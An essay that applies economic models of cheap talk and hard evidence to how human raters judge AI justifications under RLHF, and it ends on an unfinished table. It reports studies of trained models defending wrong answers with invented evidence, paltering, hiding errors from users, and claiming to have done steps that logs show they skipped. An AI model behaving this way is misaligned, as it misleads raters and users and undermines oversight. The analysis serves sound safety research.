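# Hard evidence and cheap talk in AI-generated justifications

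## The rater, the model and the justification

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and most people use one as a chatbot that answers questions. Along with an answer, it usually gives a justification, which is everything it offers in support of the answer, such as reasons, a quotation, a reference to a paper, code with a test result, or a few lines of arithmetic. A rater is a person who reads the answer and its justification and then approves, rejects or scores the answer. The rater may be a user deciding whether to rely on the answer, or someone a developer pays for judgments that will be used to train the model.

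The rater can check some parts of a justification, for instance by opening the paper. She can only believe or disbelieve other parts, such as "I am confident of this". Economists have used separate models for these two cases since the early 1980s. Hard evidence is a message that only some people can send, like a genuine deed to a house, while cheap talk is a message that anybody can send at no cost. Applying the distinction to a language model requires knowing how human ratings shape what the model writes.

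### How ratings train a model

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large body of writing. The resulting model is fluent but often unhelpful or untruthful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the training that followed. Labellers wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them. Labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs, and further training made the model more likely to produce the kind of output that ranked high. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

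People are too slow and too expensive to rate every output during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on ratings they have already collected, and use it to rate outputs in people's place, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains. In the common version, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even, and if they differ by one, 73 per cent of raters are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers can also collect more ratings as training continues. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic updated both the reward model and the assistant about once a week with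 new human judgments.

No step in this procedure compares an answer with the truth. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a remark Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores what raters tend to like as a proxy for solving the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: whether the answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what the reward model predicts that person will say. Training raises the predicted rating, but it raises correctness only to the extent that raters can tell right answers from wrong ones.

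One experiment measured how far evaluators' approval can diverge from correctness. A small model learned to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether it was right. Training raised the approval rate by 6.0 percentage points with one reward model and 9.4 with another, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the approval rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the other. The evaluators' comments showed that the model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The model was far weaker than current ones and the time limit was tight, so the percentages will not carry over to other settings. But the experiment used a standard form of training, with no instruction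 to mislead anyone.

### The objection that a model intends nothing

It is convenient to describe a model trained in this way as wanting approval whether or not its answer is right, just as economists describe a lawyer as wanting a ruling for her client whatever the facts are. The obvious objection is that a language model, unlike a lawyer, may not have aims.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue for caution in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on "scheming" AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers read meaning into behaviour that had more mundane explanations. A chimpanzee named Nim once produced 16 signs in a row that amounted to repeated requests for an orange, but he may have learned only that signing a lot brings food. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to rule out such explanations before they attribute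 beliefs and plans to a model. They also point out that a language model can play any number of roles and has no single identity that could hold a plan. On this view, a model that writes "I have checked this carefully" is continuing a text in the way such texts usually continue, without any strategy.

The reply is compatible with nearly all of this. Nim's signing is a fair illustration. An animal that signs until it gets an orange needs no theory of its trainers, but their rewards still determine what it signs.

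Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the argument an exact form. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that have it carry a larger average weight e^(βr) than answers that lack it. To put invented numbers on this, let one answer in ten mention a test result before training, and let the mention add exactly one point of reward. With β = 1 the odds of a mention, at first 1 to 9, grow by a factor of e, and the share of answers with a mention rises from 10 to 23 per cent. With β = 3 it rises to 69 per cent. The formula has no term for what the model believes or intends. It has none for whether a test took place,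 either, unless that fact somehow affects the reward.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related result for raters who see only part of what happened. In its example, an assistant installing software can send error messages where the user will not see them. If the user takes seeing no errors as a good sign, her ratings teach the assistant to hide errors. Scott Emmons, a co-author, told Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that they wanted a definition of deception "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes", so behaviour learned by trial and error can count as deception. He also described a robot that opens a refrigerator door, after which a confused owner concludes that the whole house is clean. Training would not reinforce opening the door unless this mistake earned the robot more approval. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,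 states the broader principle that one should expect AI systems to have patterns of thought that lead to behaviour which gets those patterns selected.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shopping assistant to examine whether training on approval confuses a model about the truth or makes it stop reporting it. The assistant's information showed that a product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open. Before training on customer satisfaction, a small Llama model claimed the feature in 11.8 per cent of the cases where the product lacked it and in 20.9 per cent of the open cases. After training, the figures were 67.9 and 84.5 per cent. The paper also estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options, and concluded that the model had mostly stopped reporting the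 truth rather than lost track of it. This behaviour is close to that of the sender in economic theory, but the case is a severe one because the training rewarded little besides immediate satisfaction.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. An economic sender knows its own situation, whereas a language model may have no information about whether its answer is right; Lang and colleagues' results assume that the trained system observes everything. An economic sender also picks the best of all the messages available to it. Training of the kind that Shapira and colleagues analyse can only change how often the model gives responses it already produces, and it amplifies a bias in the ratings without creating one. Some rewards also don't come from humans, such as those for writing a program that passes automatic tests. Training mainly on such rewards pushes a model to pass the tests, and a rater's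 approval matters less.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Redwood Research post, warns that different motivations can produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. "Wants approval" is therefore a fair summary of the pressure on a model's output, but a much less reliable prediction of what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

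### Senders, receivers and beliefs

Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out any report from the AI system to the rater about what the system did. A justification is such a report, and economic models of communication start with reports of this kind.

In these models, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver has to choose an action. *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (2020) describes the usual setup, in which the sender tries to get the receiver to take a particular action and the receiver's payoff depends on the action she takes. Here the sender is the trained language model and the receiver is the rater. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) implements this setup with two language models. The receiver stays fixed, while the sender is rewarded for persuading it.

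The sender's type is whatever the sender has that the receiver cannot see. A language model's type consists of whether its answer is right and what real evidence exists for it. A message is anything the sender can send, so a justification is one or more messages.

The receiver starts with a prior belief, the probability she gives to each type before she reads anything. After reading the message, she uses Bayes' rule to update her prior to a posterior belief, based on how often each type would have sent that message. She then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior, as the prompt for a simulated receiver in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) specifies.

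An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for the sender and one for the receiver, such that neither could do better by changing alone and the receiver's beliefs match what the sender does. Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had not analysed how it would.

### When approval pays

Let half of all answers be right. If the rater approves a right answer she gains 1, and if she approves a wrong one she loses 2, since acting on a bad answer costs more than a good answer brings in. Rejecting gives her 0 in either case. When she thinks the answer is right with probability p, approving is worth

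p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

on average. That is zero at p = 2/3, so she approves only if the answer is at least two-thirds likely to be right. With no further information p is 1/2, approval would cost her half a point on average, and she rejects everything. If she could see the truth she would approve the right half and earn half a point per answer, which is the most that any justification could be worth to her.

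*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025), a survey of economic work on evidence, uses a game of the same form. An employer must decide whether to hire an applicant at a fixed wage. The applicant wants the job regardless of her ability, but the employer wants to hire her only if her productivity exceeds the wage.

Right and wrong answers are equally common at the start, so the rater's belief reaches the two-thirds threshold only if the justification accompanies right answers at least twice as often as wrong ones. If 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong answers come with a worked example, an answer with one has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and she approves it. But her approvals may also train the model. If worked examples spread to 70 per cent of wrong answers, that chance falls to 53 per cent (0.8 divided by 1.5). She should then go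 back to rejecting such answers, so her old rule and the model's new output do not form an equilibrium.

### A justification in five parts

An accounts clerk gives a model a supply contract and asks for a short program that calculates interest on late payments, and for the interest due on a £2,400 invoice that is three months overdue. The model writes the program and answers £108. Its justification, invented here along with the contract and the book, follows.

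> Clause 9 of the contract says: "Interest on overdue sums accrues at 1.5 per cent per month and is not compounded." Hartley, *Late Payment in Commercial Contracts* (2019), p. 112, confirms that courts apply such clauses as written. I ran the program on 20 test invoices and all 20 gave the expected figure. For this invoice, 2,400 × 0.015 × 3 = 108. I have checked this carefully.

The rater is now in the clerk's position. She sees a quotation, a citation, a reported test result, a calculation and a bare assurance, and has to judge which of them could have accompanied a wrong answer.

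If clause 14, which the justification does not mention, exempted the first month after the due date, interest would run for two months, the correct figure would be £72, and the answer would be wrong. The model could still give the same assurance, because it can write those words even if it checked nothing. In experiments reported in *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 agreed all ten times to open files one by one, but the log of its actions recorded a shortcut every time. The paper is a single-author preprint on models from 2024 and 2025, and is better as an illustration than as an estimate of how often this happens.

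The other four parts could also accompany the wrong answer, though for different reasons. Clause 9 may say exactly what the model quoted. Hartley's book may exist and support the point about courts, or it may not exist, and the citation would look the same on the screen either way. The 20 tests may have passed because their expected figures also ignore clause 14, or the model may never have run them. The clerk can repeat the calculation in a few seconds and will get 108, because the mistake is in the number of months.

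## Assertions as cheap talk

The last sentence of the clerk's justification, "I have checked this carefully", is its plainest example of cheap talk. Wolitzky (2024) formally defines cheap talk by two conditions in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. First, the message has no direct effect on anybody's payoff and matters only by changing what the receiver believes. Second, the sender can choose from the same messages whatever the truth is. Hard evidence fails the second condition because some types of sender cannot produce it.

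Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker in a different position could have made just as easily. It need not be a lie, because the speaker may believe it. The assurance to the clerk would be cheap talk even if the model had reread the contract. Cheap talk can also be exact, since "I am 97 per cent certain" is as easy to say as "I am fairly sure".

Costly signals, which Michael Spence analysed in 1973, persuade because they are harder for some senders to produce than for others. A difficult qualification can show that a worker is able if less able workers would struggle to get it. But Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) point out in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that a fee the expert pays or receives for sending a message does not change the equilibrium if it is the same for every message. A subscription charge therefore does not make a chatbot's assurances more credible.

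Every cheap-talk game has what economists call a babbling equilibrium. The receiver ignores the messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. For messages to convey information, the sender and receiver usually need some interests in common.

### When interests partly agree

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the classic model of cheap talk. Suppose a builder knows the right budget for a job, while his client, who sets the budget, knows only that the right one is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. She wants to set the right budget, but he wants her to exceed it by a fixed amount b. Each loses the square of the distance between the budget she sets and the one they prefer. If she believed any exact figure he reported, he would report the right budget plus b, so exact honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium.

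Coarser reports can be credible. Let b be 0.12, and let the builder say "small job" when the right budget is below 0.26 and "large job" when it is above. The client does best to set the budget at the middle of the reported range, 0.13 for a small job and 0.63 for a large one. A builder whose job lies at 0.26 would like a budget of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so he is indifferent between the two reports. Builders with smaller jobs prefer 0.13 and those with larger jobs prefer 0.63, so no builder gains by misreporting.

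The same reasoning fixes the boundaries for any b. Where a range of length ℓ meets the next one, of length ℓ′, the budget that the builder would like must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This requires

ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, or ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each range is 4b longer than the one below it, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. Up to seven ranges fit when b = 0.01, four when b = 0.04 and two when b = 0.12. Once b reaches 0.25, a second range no longer fits, and only babbling remains. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions, and that under some further conditions talk conveys more when preferences are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes errors in the original proof, but the theorem was right.

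Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the builder's position across 39,569 calls. Each prompt contained the true number to six decimal places, the size of b and the payoff rule, and requested a single message. Some prompts were neutral, some instructed the model to maximise its own payoff and some stressed honesty. A statistical procedure, acting as the receiver, estimated the true number from each model's messages.

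The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. On a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.53 at b = 0.01 and 0.18 at b = 0.12, while the models averaged 0.96 and 0.82. (The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of calls.) The models typically reported the true number plus b rather than a range, so 0.40 became 0.52 when b was 0.12. A receiver who knows this can subtract b to recover the truth, but one who takes the number at face value will choose the action the sender wants. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their payoff made hardly any difference.

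Some of the models could have played the equilibrium. When a prompt revealed how many ranges the equilibrium has, GPT-5.5 named a correct one in 65 to 80 per cent of messages and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84 to 99 per cent, though the four models without extended reasoning never did. But vagueness did not benefit the models in this experiment, because the receiver had already learned each model's habits and corrected for them. The models also had no training in the game, so their frankness is little evidence of how they would behave after training for approval.

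### When the rater can only approve or reject

The words "small job" are credible because a builder with a small job does not want the largest possible budget. But a sender that wants approval wants it just as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, so if the receiver can only accept or reject, cheap talk cannot affect her decision. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) states this as a benchmark before letting the receiver check part of what the sender knows.

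Let q(m) be the chance that the rater approves after message m. The sender gets 1 from approval and 0 from rejection, whatever its type or message, so sending m gives every type an expected payoff of q(m). Suppose that senders use both m and m′ in equilibrium, and that q(m) is larger than q(m′). Every type can send every message, so a sender that uses m′ could gain by switching to m. But in equilibrium no sender can gain by switching, so all the messages in use must lead to the same chance of approval, q.

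The rater's incentives then determine q. In the earlier example, half of all answers are right, and she is willing to approve an answer only if she thinks it is at least two-thirds likely to be right. If q were above zero, she would sometimes approve after every message, so her belief after every message would have to be at least two-thirds. But those beliefs, weighted by how often each message arrives, must average to her prior of one-half, which is impossible if they are all at least two-thirds. So q is zero, and she rejects every answer however confidently the model defends it.

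If 80 per cent of answers were right, she would instead approve them all, including the wrong ones. She would earn 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4 per answer, half of what she would earn if she could tell which answers were right. In the theory, q is undetermined only when the prior is exactly two-thirds, and even then it is the same after every message.

Messages may still carry information that the rater cannot use. Suppose half of all answers sound confident and are right 60 per cent of the time, while the other half are right 40 per cent of the time. The rater rejects both kinds because neither reaches her two-thirds threshold, so changing its tone would not get the model more approvals. If her threshold were 55 per cent, she would approve the confident answers, and the confident tone would spread to wrong answers, as the worked examples did earlier.

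The proof assumes that the sender finds its best message, but training gets there gradually, if at all. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on customer satisfaction gives an idea of how far training can go. Before training, the model claimed the feature was present in 87.5 per cent of the cases where its information confirmed it, and in the smaller shares of negative and open cases given earlier. Since the three kinds of case were equally common, Bayes' rule gives a 73 per cent chance that the information confirmed the feature when the model claimed it. After training, the model made the claim in 97.8 per cent of confirmed cases but also in most of the others, so the chance fell to 39 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent a customer could have assumed without asking.

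Liang and colleagues also had another language model classify the assistant's wording. Paltering means making true statements that mislead, such as mentioning an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. After training, paltering rose by 57.8 per cent, and unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence) rose by 55.6 per cent. Paltering also became more harmful. In a regression that estimated how much each kind of wording reduced the benefit customers got from their decisions, the coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the coefficient for unverified claims stayed between −0.5 and −0.6. The clerk's model did something similar when it made only true statements about the contract but quoted clause 9 and left out clause 14.

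The direction of these changes is better supported than their size. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering rose by only 7.9 per cent and unverified claims by 9.4 per cent. Human judges also agreed little with one another on the labels, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the classifying model matched the majority of judges in 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

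### Scores on more than one criterion

A finer scale does not help by itself. If the rater marks only correctness, from 1 to 10, every type sends whichever message earns the highest mark, and the proof holds with average marks in place of approvals. But Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that a sender can convey some information when the receiver judges several qualities at once.

Suppose a rater marks accuracy and clarity separately, and the model's reward is the sum of the two marks. Each quality is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model writes "this answer is more accurate than it is clear" and the rater believes it, her estimate of accuracy rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and her estimate of clarity falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The opposite statement swaps the two estimates. The total is 1 in both cases, so making the false comparison would not raise the model's reward.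 If accuracy counted for more in the reward, the model would always say that accuracy was higher, and the rater could not rely on this comparison. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that there is always some other way to divide the cases between two messages so that both earn the same reward.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders of this kind in general. In their main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank earns 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and nothing if he passes neither. He will pass a reform only if he thinks it at least three-quarters likely to be good. If he trusted its advice completely, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. But suppose it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good and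 in a third of the cases where it is bad. That recommendation is then right three-quarters of the time, so the lawmaker is indifferent and may follow it half the time. Making its favourite recommendation less reliable has made the think tank's advice credible, because both recommendations are now worth 1 to it. Staying silent would earn it nothing.

These equilibria are fragile because the sender has to be indifferent between its messages and yet choose among them according to the truth. Wolitzky objects that even a slight preference would seem to determine the sender's choice. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model a receiver who is uncertain about the sender's preferences learns nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had been more hopeful about cases where the sender's preferences are one of a few known kinds and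 there are more criteria than kinds. However, raters rarely know exactly what a reward model favours, and training amplifies even small differences in reward. Separate marks for accuracy and clarity are therefore weak protection against a model that has learned which answers earn reward.

### Assertions found in justifications

A confidence statement such as "I am 95 per cent sure" is pure cheap talk as long as nobody compares it with results. "I verified this" differs slightly because it describes an action that may have left a record. That record could serve as evidence, but the sentence adds nothing to it. In Shin's experiments, the log showed that the model had not done what it had agreed to do.

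Readers cannot check the claim that "most experts agree" unless the model names an expert or a survey, even though it sounds like a checkable fact. Liang and colleagues class such phrases as weasel words, and in their tests of five models from 2024 these appeared in 36 to 83 per cent of responses to questions of political opinion, depending on the model. Once the model names a source, the statement becomes a citation, which is nominal evidence rather than a bare assertion.

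A model's account of its own reasoning is part hard evidence and part cheap talk. The rater can check the steps and reject an argument that does not hold together. But she cannot see how the model reached its answer, so the claim that it followed those steps is cheap talk. More reasoning also does not guarantee more candour. When Liang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering, empty rhetoric rose by about 20 per cent and paltering by more than 10 per cent.

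### Confidence that is later scored

Stated confidence changes its character if someone later compares it with the outcome and the comparison affects the model's reward. Suppose the model states a probability c that its answer is right. Training later subtracts k(1 − c)² from its reward if the answer was right and kc² if it was wrong, where k sets the size of the penalty. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

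k[(c − p)² + p(1 − p)],

which is smallest when c equals p. The message now has a direct effect on the sender's payoff, so it no longer meets the definition of cheap talk. It is not hard evidence either, because a model with a doubtful answer can still write "95 per cent" and accept a larger expected penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes of a continuum, and scored confidence lies between them.

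How close it is to cheap talk depends on k. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the model, and the rater approves whenever c is at least two-thirds. If an answer is 40 per cent likely to be right, the model can win approval by claiming two-thirds, at an extra expected penalty of k × (0.267)², or about 0.07k. The model gains by exaggerating unless k is above 14. If the answer is 60 per cent likely to be right, k would have to exceed 225 to remove that gain. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies a related model with a second channel in which misreporting lowers the sender's payoff, and finds that it approaches pure cheap talk as that loss becomes small.

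The penalty also has to affect the model. If the clerk discovers the missing month a year later and nobody uses her discovery in training, any confidence the model stated about the £108 was cheap talk.

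## Hard evidence and what it reveals

Any model can state high confidence if it accepts the penalty, but some senders cannot produce hard evidence at any price.

### What a message proves

Ben-Porath and colleagues define hard evidence by listing, for each type t, the set M(t) of messages that this type can send. A message m proves that the sender is one of the types whose set contains m, and it proves nothing else. Their example is a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. A pianist can play a sonata (c) or bang on the keys at random (r), while anyone else can only bang:

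M(pianist) = {c, r} and M(non-pianist) = {r}.

Playing a sonata proves that the player is a pianist because only a pianist can do it. Anyone can bang on the keys, so banging doesn't show whether the player is a pianist. Cheap talk is the special case in which every type of sender has the same set of messages available.

What a message proves therefore depends on who else could have sent it. As Ben-Porath and colleagues point out, a deed with a woman's name on it proves only that she has owned a house or has acquired a forged document. Likewise, a model could write the clerk's citation of Hartley's book even if no such book existed, so the citation is in every type's set of possible messages. Only the book itself, with the passage on page 112, could rule anything out. The classic models leave forgery aside. A sender may be silent or vague, but whatever it shows is genuine, and the receiver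 can see that it is.

Genuine evidence may prove less than it seems to. The quotation of clause 9 proves that the contract contains that clause, but the contract could also contain an exemption like clause 14.

Proof can also be one-sided, with a claim easier to prove than its opposite. In *Hotelling Lectures*, Lipman (2023) gives the example of a person with $20, who can show that she has at least that much but can't show that she isn't hiding more. Similarly, a model can prove that a contract contains an exemption by quoting the exemption, but to prove that there is none, it would have to show the whole contract.

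### Unravelling

Suppose that answers have a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally common, and that the rater scores each answer at the quality she expects it to have. The model's objective is a high score. It can prove the quality of its answer without penalty, or it can say nothing.

If no answer came with proof, the rater would score them all 2.5. Proof would then raise the score of a quality 4 answer to 4. Once all such answers come with proof, an answer without proof must be of quality 1, 2 or 3, so the rater scores it 2. Answers of quality 3 now gain from proof, and when they have it too, the score for an answer without proof falls to 1.5. Then answers of quality 2 gain from proof, and only those of quality 1 are left without it. The rater ends up scoring every answer correctly, although the model's bad answers would have scored higher if their quality had stayed hidden.

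Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains what economists call unravelling with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller is not allowed to lie about the number, but he can be vague and say "there are at least six". The buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

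A buyer who reasons this way has sceptical beliefs, meaning she assumes the worst that is consistent with what the seller has proved. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this "extreme skepticism". In the scoring example, proof that the quality is "2 or 4" earns a 2, and proof that it is "at least 3" earns a 3. The model can then do no better than rule out every quality below the true one. If it does, the rater's worst-case assumption is always correct.

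Ben-Porath and colleagues show that every equilibrium of this game has sceptical beliefs, meaning that each message is scored at the lowest quality of answer that could send it. If a message scored higher, an answer of that lowest quality could send it and score more than its true quality. Unravelling means that no answer scores more than its true quality in equilibrium.

Unravelling is certain as long as each type can prove something that rules out all the types below it, even if the model cannot prove everything. Lipman's $20 example meets this condition, since showing the money rules out every smaller sum. If a model could prove only upper limits, such as "at most 3", it could not show that a good answer was better than a bad one.

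The model does not have to follow the argument either, because training on the rater's scores would reward giving proof whenever that raised the score. But the rater does have to draw the right conclusion when an answer comes without proof. If she kept giving such answers 2.5, the average for all answers, the model would give no proof for answers of quality 1 and 2. Those answers average 1.5, so she would overrate them by a full point on average.

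### When the rater only approves or rejects

A rater who gives scores rewards every improvement in her estimate of an answer, but a rater who only approves or rejects may not. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that with the second kind of rater, unravelling can fail even if every right answer has a perfect proof.

As before, let the rater gain 1 by approving a right answer and lose 2 by approving a wrong one, but let three-quarters of all answers be right. Approving an answer without evidence is then worth 3 × 3/4 − 2 = 1/4 on average, so she is willing to do it. A model with a right answer then has no reason to show its proof. The proof would raise her belief that the answer is right from 3/4 to 1, but she would approve it anyway. So no answer comes with proof, and she approves them all, including the quarter that are wrong.

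The same game has a better equilibrium for her. If she rejects answers without proof, every right answer will come with proof and only wrong answers will lack it. She is then right to reject answers without proof, and she earns 3/4 per answer instead of 1/4. The answers and the available evidence are the same in both equilibria, which differ only in what she infers from a missing proof. When only half of all answers are right, she would reject answers without proof in any case, so right answers need proof to be accepted and the bad equilibrium disappears.

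Vague proof can also get poor answers approved. Suppose the answers have the same four qualities as before and the rater approves any answer whose expected quality is at least 2.9. With no information she expects 2.5 and rejects. If answers of quality 2, 3 and 4 all come with the same proof that they are better than 1, their average quality is 3, so she approves them. Answers of quality 3 and 4 would gain nothing from a more exact proof, and full disclosure would get those of quality 2 rejected. A sceptical rater would read "better than 1" as meaning 2 and reject the answer. Lipman connects the sender's best equilibrium in such games with Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the sender decides in advance what the receiver will learn.

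### When some right answers have no evidence

Scepticism about silence is fair only if good answers always have evidence. Milgrom notes that his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is an extreme assumption. Without that assumption, silence may have an innocent explanation.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In the model that economists took from his work, some senders can prove their type and others have no evidence, and the receiver cannot tell whether a sender who shows no evidence has none or is hiding it.

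In the earlier case, half of all answers are right and the rater needs a chance of at least two-thirds to approve one. If 80 per cent of right answers have evidence and no wrong ones do, then out of 1,000 answers, 400 are right and have evidence, 100 are right and have none, and 500 are wrong. She approves the 400. Only 100 of the other 600 are right, so a lack of evidence lowers the chance that an answer is right from 1/2 to 1/6, and she rejects them all. She earns 0.4 per answer, compared with 0.5 if she knew which answers were right.

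The 100 right answers without evidence are less credible than they would be if no answers came with evidence. Approving some of the answers without evidence would not help the rater, even as a policy announced in advance, because she would approve five wrong answers for every right one. The problem would remain even if most answers were right. If 90 per cent were right, and 80 per cent of those came with evidence, an answer without evidence would still have only a 64 per cent chance of being right.

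When the rater gives scores, unravelling starts but stops partway. Suppose half of the answers at each of the four quality levels have evidence. A silent answer initially scores 2.5, so answers of quality 3 and 4 that have evidence show it. The remaining silent answers are all those without evidence, plus those of quality 1 and 2 with evidence. Their average quality is 13/6, or about 2.2. An answer of quality 2 would lower its score by showing its evidence, so the process stops.

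In general, the score v\* for silence has to satisfy

v\* = E[v | the sender has no evidence, or v ≤ v\*],

where v is the true quality and E stands for the average. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that exactly one value of v\* does so, whatever the distribution of quality. In the example, an excellent answer with no evidence gets the same 2.2 as a terrible answer whose evidence the model has held back. If 80 per cent of answers had evidence, silence would score 1.75, and as that share approaches 100 per cent the score falls to 1, as in the original argument.

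A sender's later disclosures sometimes reveal that it withheld evidence earlier. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Kwon (1988) considers a case in which investors learn bad news for themselves and managers then release information showing that the news is less bad than feared. The timing suggests that the managers had been withholding this information. The clerk might become similarly suspicious if she found clause 14 herself and the model immediately quoted another clause that limits it. But the inference is weaker for a language model, which may have looked for the limiting clause only after she asked.

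### When evidence is costly to show

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia studied senders who always have evidence but must pay to present it. Let quality be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and let showing proof cost c points. If every answer below some quality x is silent, silence scores x/2. An answer of quality x would get x with proof, but only x − c after the cost. It is therefore on the borderline when

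x − c = x/2, or x = 2c.

When disclosure has a cost of one point, senders with the worst 20 per cent of answers stay silent, and at two points the share rises to 40 per cent. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's general results. The threshold for disclosure rises with the cost and falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms the sender more.

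Unlike a flat penalty on cheap talk, a penalty for showing evidence reduces what the receiver learns. If raters mark down long justifications, training penalizes a language model in a similar way for including evidence. The model would then drop evidence from middling answers first, because evidence improves their ratings less than it improves those of excellent answers.

Some evidence is also hard for the receiver to understand. Grossman compares facts about a doctor that are easy to state and check, such as his medical school and the number of malpractice suits against him, with his contribution to the study of ulcers. That contribution is his best evidence and would be useful to the patient if she could understand it, but explaining it might require teaching her four years of medicine. The doctor might be tempted to say instead that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. This is quick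 to say but too vague to verify, so the patient would learn nothing from it.

### When there is room for only some of the evidence

Even if evidence is easy to show, a sender may have too much of it to show it all. Economists call an evidence structure normal if each sender can, in effect, show everything it has. A pianist who plays both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece does not meet this condition. Whichever style she chooses, someone who plays only that style could have played the same piece, so she can't prove that she plays both.

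In a model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, a seller has several facts but can prove only one. Suppose a product has three features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer pays a price equal to the number of good features she expects. If the seller picks one of the good features at random and proves it, the buyer learns only that there is at least one, and she expects 12/7 good features, or about 1.7.

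The buyer could learn more if the seller always checked the features in a fixed order and proved the first good one. If the seller proves feature 1, she learns nothing about the other two and pays 2. If the seller proves feature 2, she infers that feature 1 is bad, so she pays 1.5. If the seller proves feature 3, she infers that both of the others are bad, so she pays only 1. The seller has no reason to break the order, because skipping a good feature would lower the price.

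Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, conclude that rules restricting the sender's choice of what to show can make disclosure more informative. For contracts, a rater could expect a justification to address exceptions first. If the clerk's model instead began with clause 9, the rater would have reason to suspect that it could not rule out an exception. Without such a rule, a sender that wants approval chooses the evidence and can mislead the rater with items that are all true.

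### Three favourable findings out of ten

A model answers that a medical treatment works, and its justification describes three studies. All three are real, the model reports them accurately, and they all favour the treatment. Suppose half of such answers are right. Each study independently has a 70 per cent chance of favouring the treatment if it works and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't.

If somebody had picked the three studies at random, three favourable results would be (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7 times as likely for a treatment that works as for one that does not. The answer would have a 93 per cent chance (12.7/13.7) of being right, and the rater would approve it.

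But suppose that the model had ten studies, had room for three, and showed favourable ones whenever it could. The rater then learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. This happens 99.8 per cent of the time if the treatment works, and 61.7 per cent of the time if it does not. The chance that the answer is right is therefore

0.998 / (0.998 + 0.617) = 0.62,

which is below her threshold of two-thirds, so she should reject it. Her conclusion depends heavily on where the three studies came from.

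| How the rater came to see three favourable studies | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Random choice of three | 93% |
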